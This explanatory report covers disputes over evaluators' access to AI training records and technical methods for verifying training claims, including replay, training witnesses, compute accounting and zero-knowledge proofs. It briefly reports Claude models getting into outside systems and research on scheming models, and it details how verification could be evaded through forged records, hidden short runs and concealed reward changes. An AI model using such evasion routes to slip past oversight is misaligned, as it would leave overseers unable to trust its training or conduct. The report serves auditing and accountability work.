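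Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Chen, evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that the disputed run is OpenAI's largest RL run by computing power.

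The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because OpenAI's largest RL run could also be one part of one model's training, which includes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before RL. El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports a stronger reply from an OpenAI staff member known as Roon, who said that the part is the whole training run of a frontier model called "GPT-Next". If he meant every stage of training, the scope is considerably wider than an RL run, but Chen's description doesn't establish that.

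Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient to check what Apollo is supposed to assess, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That seems right if "training did not incentivise subversion" covers all the training that shaped OpenAI's models, because even complete records of one run don't show what the others incentivised. Apollo could reach a conclusion about a narrower claim, such as "this run did not incentivise subversion". When the report appears, readers will need to check which claim it supports.

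Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly identified a request for access that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI denied Apollo something essential or the two were still negotiating. Apollo has not announced a date for its report.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

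Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Evaluators in its summer trial did not have that freedom.

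A right to approve a report matters more than a right to redact it, because a company can withhold approval to stop publication. If the chatbot company chose to approve only favourable reports, the public would see a report when its training was clean and no report otherwise. Readers could infer something from a missing report only if they knew that an evaluator had finished the work.

A grader's instructions or a method for generating training data could be valuable to a competitor, and Reuters reports that companies worry about evaluators carrying such information to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder for a small organisation to gain the experience across developers that Apollo considers important.

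The document needed to check a claim about rewards may be one the developer wants to keep secret. If the chatbot company redacted its graders' instructions, an evaluator could still publish that none of them mentioned users' opinions, but readers would have to take the evaluator's word for it, so the evaluator's independence would matter much more.

An evaluator may also soften a report without any contractual pressure. METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

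### Money and business ties

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which Anthropic will fund directly. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture became business partners in December 2025 and have a joint business group, and that each plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. The partnership appears to breach the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A consultancy that helped sell a chatbot to its own clients would have a financial reason to hope its evaluation found no problems with the chatbot's training.

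Faculty's access and reporting terms were still unsettled when Reuters reported on them in October, so it is too early to say whether the team could check a claim about rewards. METR has a separate role at Anthropic, investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems. Its proposed method for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove one source of pressure on the evaluators, but Anthropic would still control their access.

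OpenAI's assessors have ties to the company too. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo developed tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They also developed and tested a way of training models to scheme less, so Apollo may now have to judge training that builds on its own work. Goodfire's tie was potentially closer. According to a report by The Information, cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

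Apollo Research's past collaboration with OpenAI doesn't mean it will assess the company leniently. It has withheld a verdict from another major developer, declining in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Qualified evaluators with no history of collaboration would also be hard to find, because few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

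### Whether companies have to let evaluators in

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord is voluntary and one page long, and according to Reuters it does not specify how the reviews should be conducted. A company that signed it could therefore invite evaluators to examine one training run and say it had kept its commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord.

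In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for conditions like those it sets out to become standard and enforceable. In the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, an enforceable right of access would let someone other than OpenAI decide whether a request was reasonable. At present, evaluators who consider their access inadequate can complain publicly, report that they reached no conclusion, or leave.

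Lawsuits are another way to obtain internal records. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not show an invited evaluator, but only documents relevant to the case. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" over its AI systems, but the case does not concern rewards for changing users' opinions.

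## Checking a training run by replaying parts of it

An evaluator or a court may obtain a company's training record and still not know whether to believe it. The chatbot company could hand over a log of prompts, replies and rewards from a run other than the one that produced its chatbot. One way to check the record is to repeat some of the training. If, according to the record, a certain batch of data turned one checkpoint into the next, a verifier can load the first checkpoint, train it on that batch, and see whether the result matches the second.

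### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but doesn't know how training produced them. The owner could therefore prove ownership by producing the training history, provided that faking one takes at least as much computation as training the model.

During training, the prover logs four things:

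- the weights, once every *k* steps
- which data points went into each step
- a hash of those data points, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The prover encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp. If the data are private, the prover can at first publish only their hashes, then reveal the data for the steps the verifier wants to repeat. The hashes prevent the prover from inventing suitable data in the meantime.

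The verifier first examines the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, a statistical test can check this. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the weights of a small image classifier stopped looking random after about seven training steps, and those of a larger one after a single step. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data). For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps with the logged data and settings, and accepts the result if

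*d(W′, W) ≤ δ*.

Here *W* is the later checkpoint in the log, *W′* is the verifier's version of it, *d* is the distance between them and *δ* is a tolerance.

The largest changes between checkpoints are the most suspicious because honest training usually makes small ones, while a forger who attaches an invented history to a real model has to include a large change somewhere. Checking only the largest changes also saves work. An epoch in the experiments had 390 steps, so a verifier who checked its three largest changes between checkpoints 13 steps apart would repeat 39 steps, or 10%.

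### Why a repeated run does not match

The verifier needs a tolerance because two runs with the same data and settings usually produce different weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs, the chips on which most models train, split each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of the additions can vary. Each small difference changes the weights that the next training step starts from.

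Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these differences grow. They trained the small image classifier twice with the same starting weights, data order and settings. By the end, the two copies were 0.955 times as far apart as two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they repeated one step at a time from the logged checkpoints, the difference was only about 0.001 on the same scale. Software options that force more consistent calculations reduced the full-run difference to 0.569, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate.

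A verifier therefore has to repeat short segments, each starting from a logged checkpoint, and accept results that are close enough, because it can't repeat a whole run and compare the final weights. Honest companies will fail the check if the tolerance is too small, and a forger could pass if it is too large.

Later research showed that forgers could exploit this tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes false records that passed verification and took a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It also reports that checking only some of the updates can let an adversary influence which ones the verifier checks. A verifier could prevent that by choosing segments at random after receiving the record, but the tolerance would remain a problem because nobody has a precise enough model of how hardware noise affects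 training to set it optimally.

A formal security proof would also have to show that knowing the final weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to construct a valid training history. Fang and colleagues say this depends on open problems in learning theory, including whether a given set of final weights could have come from only one training path. They conclude that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning requires a better understanding of how deep learning works.

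### From work done to a true record

Proof-of-learning is designed to test whether the prover did the work of training, so an attack counts as successful only if it takes less computing power than training would. A company that wants to hide a reward for changing users' opinions has already done that work, and it might be willing to use extra computing power to produce a convincing false record.

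In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asks how governments could check that companies follow rules on training. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the intermediate checkpoints. From an authentic transcript, a verifier could learn what kind of data the developer used or what fraction of the steps used RL. The verifier would have to establish that the transcript produces the model's weights and that the developer could not have found a different transcript that also produces them, a problem Shavit defined but did not solve.

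In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed the part that concerns data and called it Proof-of-Training-Data. They kept the replayed segments and added two tests.

The first test fixes the random seed, a number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices. In this case the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The company can't pick it freely, because it has to calculate it from the data:

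*s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)*.

*H* is the hash function, *d₁* to *dₐ* are the data points, and ∘ means joining the results end to end. The last term is a number the company chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document produces a new seed and an unrelated data order. If a company swapped a persuasive conversation for a harmless one after training, its checkpoints would no longer match the order the new dataset required.

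The second test uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well for a while after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

*M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d* and then gradually falls. A verifier can calculate it for 1% of the data in each segment and see whether the peaks come where the transcript says they should.

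The pattern appeared in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), and in published models with up to a billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models. The test detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and segments trained without some of the declared data. The new tests added about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of replaying segments.

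Undeclared additions are much harder to catch this way. If the company trains on everything it declared plus 2,000 conversations that ended with a voter switching sides, the declared texts still show their peaks, and the verifier can't test the extra conversations without knowing about them.

Replaying a segment of the run can reveal data added to it, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one segment, the replayed weights ended up measurably far from the logged ones. If the company spreads its additions over most of the run, a few randomly chosen segments will probably include some. A large addition in one place would move the weights suspiciously far there. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and a short burst of training on persuasive conversations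 could be such an addition.

### Replays that match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the tolerance altogether. They consider a client who pays another company to train a model and later suspects the company did something else. The client can ask an auditor to repeat the whole training run. The approach is called optimistic because everyone accepts the result unless somebody challenges it.

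The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. But two nearly equal results can still round differently if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. Whenever a result is close to a boundary, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

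This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model's weights. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged rounding choices at each step, so predicting which ones it would need could shrink the log considerably.

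Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. Both sides hash the weights at every checkpoint, then combine the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole run. If the two final hashes agree, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides work back through the combined hashes, comparing them until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds, and a judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

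Because the method allows no tolerance for small differences, even one undeclared conversation would normally change the hashes. But the auditor has to see the company's data and repeat all the training, which makes the method far too expensive for routine checks on the largest models. It also requires at least one honest auditor. Srivastava and colleagues leave training spread over many machines to future work.

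### A record of every step

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, proposed a way to check steps while training is still under way. A program running alongside the training writes a record of every step, which contains:

- a compressed version, or sketch, of the weights before and after the step
- a fingerprint of the optimiser state, the running totals that help the training algorithm decide how to change the weights
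- a hash of the data batch.

Each record also includes a hash of the previous record, so nobody can change or remove a record without breaking the chain. Once the result of a step is on record, a random number calculated from the record determines whether the program will replay that step. The trainer can't predict which steps the program will replay, so the trainer can't behave honestly only on those. In the main tests, the program replayed 1% of steps.

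The sketch makes this fast enough to use at every step. The program multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result, which is a little like a set of weighted totals of a long column of figures. Anyone who wants to alter one figure without changing any of the totals must alter many others too. Liu and Sharma prove that if the sketch keeps *l* totals for a row of weights, any change that leaves them all the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row.

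They tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The researchers also tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing its sketch, and every altered model they report failed the check.

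A verifier can check the finished record without seeing the company's data or training method. The record also contains fingerprints of short passages of training text, so if an employee leaked a conversation in which the chatbot changed a voter's mind, for example, an auditor could test whether that text was in the recorded training data.

However, the replays take place on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify the program that writes the record, which they obscure before distributing. Part of the program shares a software environment with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection for that part as "best-effort". This may be enough for academic researchers competing on a public leaderboard, which is one use they propose, but a large AI company with skilled security engineers and a reason to cheat would be much harder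 to stop. The design also allows for zero-knowledge proofs, which would replace the assumption about the program with cryptography but make the system much slower.

### How many false steps a random replay catches

Suppose a run contains *k* false steps, meaning steps that don't follow the declared procedure, and the verifier replays each step with probability *p*. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one is

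*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 3% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the verifier replays a fixed fraction of the steps, the chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not on the length of the run. A hundred false steps are as likely to be detected in a run of a million steps as in a run of a thousand, but the verifier has to replay a thousand times as many steps.

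In the Old Bailey experiment, a hundred steps of training brought small models close to the largest shift in belief that the juror allowed. Replaying 1% of steps would miss a burst of that length 37% of the time, while replaying 3% would take three times the work and reduce the chance of missing it to about 5%.

The formula also assumes that the company gets only one attempt. If the company could quietly abandon any run in which the verifier caught it and start again, it would get 100 false steps past a 1% replay after about three tries on average. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each run before it begins and treat an abandoned run as a failure. A company may have good reasons to stop a run, such as a hardware fault, so someone would have to investigate those cases.

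Finally, the formula assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it, but Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee. In the worst case, the trainer finds a change to the weights that leaves both the sketch and the optimiser state as they should be. The guarantee then depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight, which reveals the change only if that weight was altered. If the change affected a tenth of the weights, replaying 1% of the steps would give only a 0.1% chance of catching each false step, and all 500 false steps would go undetected 61% of the time. Nothing in their experiments came close to this, and the measured detection rates almost exactly matched the theoretical estimates, but the experiments cover only the attacks that the researchers thought to try.

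### Replaying reinforcement learning

A successful replay shows that the logged data and settings produce the logged weights. Someone still has to examine the reward data, reward models and graders to find out whether the model was rewarded for changing users' opinions. Replay helps because the auditor then knows that the 30,000 conversations in a sample came from the run that produced the chatbot.

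RL is harder to replay than pretraining because the model writes much of the data during training. The protocol by Choi and colleagues requires a company to calculate a seed from the training data in advance, which it can't do with data that don't exist yet. The protocol also has a version for data that arrive in batches, with a new seed for each batch, if every batch is large enough. A company might adapt this version to RL by collecting a large set of scored replies before each round of updates, but the paper doesn't test that.

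A company can still commit to some parts of an RL run in advance by publishing their hashes. It has to log the rest as training proceeds.

| Part of the run | What the company can fix beforehand | What it has to log during training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full list | Which prompts each step used |
| Replies | The seed for the model's random choices | The full text, and the checkpoint that wrote it |
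| Graders and reward models | Code, instructions and weights | Every score, and every change of version |
| Simulated users | The model and its instructions | Everything they wrote |
| Human ratings | The instructions to raters | Each rating, its time and the reply it concerned |
| Weights | The starting checkpoint and the settings | A hash or sketch after every step |

The company also has to send hashes of its log to an outsider during the run. Otherwise it could finish training, write a cleaner log and hash that one instead. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, sending the latest hash every evening would commit the company to everything logged up to that point.

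The verifier then has to repeat the replies, the scores and the weight update for each step. Suppose the chatbot company has committed to a grader that scores accuracy, but for 100 steps it uses one that awards a point when a simulated voter switches sides. Repeating only the updates would not reveal the substitution, because the logged scores did produce the logged weights. The verifier has to run the promised grader on the logged replies and compare its scores with the logged ones.

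This matters for Training Witnesses, which replays updates. In an RL run, the batch would include the scores, and the record would show which scores the company used but not how it obtained them. Liu and Sharma tested their system on pretraining, which involves no grader. They say the method works for any self-contained update, so it could probably cover the update step in RL, but someone would have to build a separate check on scoring.

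Scores are easy to repeat if they come from a program that compares an answer with a key, since it should give the same result every time. A language-model grader may not, because of hardware noise and any randomness in its output, so the verifier would again need a tolerance. The company also has to keep every version of the grader. If it used another developer's model through the internet and that developer has since withdrawn it, nobody can repeat the scoring.

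Reproducing the replies is difficult for a similar reason. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, and everything after it may then differ. The verifier could instead calculate how likely the logged checkpoint was to write the logged reply. If the checkpoint gave most of the reply's words a negligible probability, the reply probably came from somewhere else, such as a file of persuasive speeches.

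Human ratings can't be replayed, because a user who gave the referendum reply a thumbs-up last March can't read it again for the first time. A hash can show that the company hasn't changed the rating since logging it, but not that the user gave it. For a reward based on user ratings, the verifier can therefore confirm only what the company did with the ratings it says it received.

### Stages outside the record

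A hidden training stage could come before, during or after the recorded run. If it came afterwards, the released weights won't match the last recorded checkpoint, so comparing the two is enough to detect it. A stage during the run causes a change between two checkpoints that training on the declared data can't reproduce, and the chance of finding it depends on how many segments the verifier replays.

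A hidden training stage before the recorded run would leave no gap in the record. If the company's "base model" had already learned to win over simulated voters, every recorded step could be genuine and every replay would succeed. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, so their record wouldn't reveal the earlier training either.

Jia and colleagues suggest a chain of proofs, in which every run that starts from an existing model comes with a proof of how that model was trained, and so on back to random weights. If the chain were complete, any extra stage would have to fall between two recorded checkpoints, where replays could find it. Checking that no stage was left out would then no longer depend on the company's own list.

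Building such a chain would take a lot of effort, because the company would need a replayable record of its entire pretraining. The chance that an honest company passes falls with each link. If hardware noise causes 2% of honest proofs to fail, an honest chain of five proofs will pass only about 90% of the time. Few companies could produce these records for models they trained before anyone asked for such records. For these models, a verifier may have to accept an existing checkpoint as the starting point and say so in the conclusion.

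Even a perfect chain covers only the chatbot's own weights. Replays would match even if a teacher model or a reward model had passed on a preference for persuasion, so each model that supplied data or scores needs its own record.

### Accounting for a company's computing

Outsiders could also look for hidden runs by counting computing power instead of checkpoints, since all training uses chips. If an outsider knew how many chips a company had and how each had been used, a run missing from the company's list would show up as unexplained computing time.

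Shavit describes how this could work. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips for these hashes and for signs of tampering. For every hash they found, the company would have to supply a transcript of a training run that produced the hashed weights. Governments would also track who buys chips, so that a company couldn't keep a secret stock. This is only a design, and it depends on hardware features that many existing chips lack.

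The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the size of the run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days. If a rule covered training runs larger than GPT-3's, catching a run twice that size at a company with 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year. If the threshold were about 30 times higher, 771 would be enough.

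A run that taught a chatbot to persuade could be thousands of times smaller. Suppose it used eight chips for two days, or 16 chip-days. At one snapshot every ten chip-days, the run would leave 1.6 snapshots on average and would have a 20% chance of leaving none, so inspectors could miss it even if they examined every chip the company owned. If they examined 1% of the chips, they would have about a 1.5% chance of finding a snapshot from the run.

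Adding up the company's total computing use wouldn't help much either. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If its accounts were accurate to within 1%, up to 365,000 chip-days could be unexplained, enough for more than 22,000 runs of that size. Shavit acknowledges that the system doesn't apply to small-scale training or fine-tuning, much of which can run on consumer chips that nobody would monitor.

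It is also hard to tell what a chip was doing. Shavit notes that there is no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. RL makes this harder because the model spends part of the run writing replies, as it does when serving customers. A company could describe some of that work as ordinary use of the chatbot.

Compute accounting is more useful for detecting large omissions. It could reveal that a company had pretrained a second, undisclosed model, which might have served as a teacher. To find a short run that rewarded persuasion, an outsider would do better to trace the chatbot's weights back through every recorded step, then do the same for each model that supplied the chatbot's data or rewards.

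## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

To trace a chatbot's weights back through every recorded training step, a verifier normally needs the training data, the weights and enough computers to repeat the work. Few companies would agree to provide these. Researchers have developed two ways to check a training step without revealing the data or weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company gives the verifier a mathematical proof that it carried out the step as declared. With attested hardware, a chip signs a statement about the program it ran, and the verifier has to trust the chip's maker.

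### Proving one update step

The company first publishes commitments, such as hashes, to four files: the weights before the step, the batch of training data, the training code, and the weights after the step. It then proves this statement:

*I know weights, data and code that match the first three commitments, and running the code on them produces weights that match the fourth.*

The verifier learns that the statement is true but sees none of the four files.

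To produce the proof, the company has to write the step as a set of equations, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain. Consider a model with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input *x* by *w* to predict a number *y*. Training reduces the squared error of the prediction. With a learning rate of 1/16, one step comes to four equations:

- *p = wx* (the prediction)
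- *e = p − y* (the error)
- *g = 2xe* (the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change)
- *16w′ = 16w − g* (the new weight *w′*).

If *w* is 3, *x* is 2 and *y* is 10, then *p* is 6, *e* is −4, *g* is −16 and the new weight is 4. If a company claimed a new weight of 5, the last equation would not hold, because its two sides would be 80 and 64.

To let the verifier check the equations without seeing the numbers, the company turns the equations into polynomials. The verifier tests these at random points chosen after the company has committed to its numbers. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier chooses from *N* points, a false claim passes a test with probability at most *d/N*. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which makes *N* roughly 10⁷⁷. The company also masks its answers with random numbers so that the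 answers don't reveal the weights.

A real step has billions of weights and far more equations, but the proof works the same way. To cover a whole run, the company links the proofs by using each step's commitment to the new weights as the next step's commitment to the old weights. For an RL step, as with replay, the company would need a separate proof of how it obtained the scores.

### What these proofs have cost so far

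The first systems could handle only very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues that worked for models such as logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Kaizen, from 2024, could prove the training of an image classifier. VeriLoRA (2026) extended proofs to large language models, but only for fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons.

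| System | What the company proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds, for part of the calculation |

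The times come from different hardware and settings, so they are not directly comparable. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one and takes less than 0.2 seconds for VFT. VFT can also combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate.

According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as the step itself takes. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took nine days to post-train. At that ratio, proving its post-training would take almost 25 years on the same computers.

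Proofs take so much computation partly because they use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips get their speed from calculating with short numbers of 8 or 16 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Doing this for one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte chip.

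These systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one GPUs normally perform. A company that trained its chatbot in the usual way could prove a very similar training step, but not the exact one that produced its weights.

### Proofs about steps and proofs about results

Papers use the phrase "proof of training" for two different claims. VeriLoRA proves that a developer carried out a particular update. zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, proves that a finished checkpoint achieves a declared objective, such as a low error in predicting text, but does not prove how the developer trained it.

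In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses the objective and the company commits to its model's weights. The auditor picks the test texts only after that, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company then runs the model on the texts and proves that the score is correct. The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover any training steps. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but those times cover only the main operations in the model.

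A proof of this kind can't rule out other training objectives. Suppose the chatbot company proves that its model scores 90% on an auditor's maths test. It could also have trained the model on 2,000 conversations that ended with a voter switching sides, and that training might not have changed the score. Liang and colleagues contrast their proof with Garg and colleagues' proof that a declared algorithm produced the model from a committed dataset.

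An auditor could choose a more relevant objective, such as how much more probability the checkpoint gives to one-sided replies than an earlier checkpoint did. The company could then prove the result without revealing either set of weights. That would be good evidence of how the model now behaves, but it would not directly verify the company's statement about what it rewarded.

### A design for the largest pretraining runs

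Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, one minute of training would take almost a year. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that a different design would add only 2 to 10%. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its training specification, its dataset and the starting weights.
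2. At every step, the company's GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model. A device that the auditor has attached to the network hashes the data passing between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The company repeats the calculation and proves in zero knowledge that those entries follow from the specification and match the hashes.

The network device matters because the company produces all the other hashes itself. Without the device's independent hashes, the company could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

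Most of the saving comes from checking less. The GPUs do the calculation outside the proof, which only has to confirm selected results. Checking 4,605 random entries leaves about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing a deviation that affects 1% of all entries, but a 63% chance of missing one that affects only 1 entry in 10,000. An undeclared conversation in a batch would probably affect a much larger share of entries than that, since every example contributes to the change in the weights. But the auditor still has to pick a step that contains such a conversation, and the odds of that are the same as when replaying random steps.

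The estimate of 2 to 10% is for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and would add $2 million to $10 million to a run costing $100 million. Most of that would pay for making GPUs give exactly the same result every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base this part of the estimate on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, where making results repeatable added 1.6 to 8.2%. The estimate doesn't include the proofs, which they expect to cost a fraction of a percent more. But their figures imply that proving one complete step of the larger model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so an auditor could not ask for such a proof often.

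Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that the gradients in a training step were calculated correctly when the GPU uses its ordinary arithmetic. No one had done this for a full language model, and they say a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are another difficulty, because a run of this size might have hundreds of random errors and a company could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them.

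If the design worked, it would help rule out rewards used before the recorded run began, which replay can't detect. The company could commit in advance to a pretraining run with no RL phase, and each later proof would check that commitment. A verifier could then accept the resulting base model as a starting point without seeing the data.

Short training runs could still go undetected. The network device records only traffic between machines, and a typical AI server holds eight GPUs. A company could use one such server for a two-day experiment that rewards persuasion, and the device would have no traffic to record.

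The design also doesn't yet cover RL post-training, where developers use most rewards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what they would have to add:

- the random seeds that determine the model's replies, so that the company can prove its model wrote them
- a commitment to any earlier checkpoint that training uses as a reference
- the rule that gives the rewards, or a commitment to the reward model, which would need its own record of training
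- extra checks for RL methods that ignore part of an update when the model changes too much.

They recommend starting with RL on maths and code, where a fixed rule can check the answer. That is sensible engineering, but those rewards are the least likely to favour opinion change, and the graders and reward models that might favour it would come later.

### Proving that a reward model gave a score

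*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for proving that a particular reward model gave a particular score. The owner commits to the reward model's weights, scores a reply, and produces a proof that the committed weights led to that score. The proof is tied to the request, the model and its numerical settings, so nobody can attach it to a different conversation. Ordinary proofs often lack these ties. In the researchers' tests, a more generic system accepted a valid proof even after they had substituted another request or another model's commitment.

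This would catch a secret change of reward model, because the chatbot company could not prove that the new model's scores came from the model it had committed to.

The time needed for a proof depends on the size of the reward model and the length of the text in tokens. The last two columns show the time for one proof multiplied by the number of scores, assuming a single machine with one A100 GPU.

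| Reward model and text | One score | 30,000 scores | One million scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | 17 days | 1.6 years |
| 1 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds | 33 days | 3.0 years |
| 3 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds | 43 days | 3.9 years |
| 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | 72 days | 6.5 years |

With 1,000 such machines, a company could prove a million scores in 14 to 57 hours. A run with about 8.2 million scores, like the example in the discussion of reward logs, would take up to 20 days. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a large developer.

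Proving only a sample of the scores would take less computation. The company could commit to every score during training, and the verifier could later pick 30,000 at random and ask for proofs. If the company had used a different reward model for 1 score in 10,000, the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one score that the company couldn't prove. One machine would need between 17 and 72 days to produce the proofs, and the verifier could check each one in about 2 to 5 seconds.

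The proofs cover scores from a simplified version of the reward model, which agreed with the original on which of two answers was better in 93.5 to 99% of comparisons. The average difference in score ranged from 0.09 to 2.3 and grew with the length of the text. If a company used the original model in training, the check would have to allow for these differences, and a small bonus for persuasion could go undetected within that allowance. Training with the simplified model would avoid this problem.

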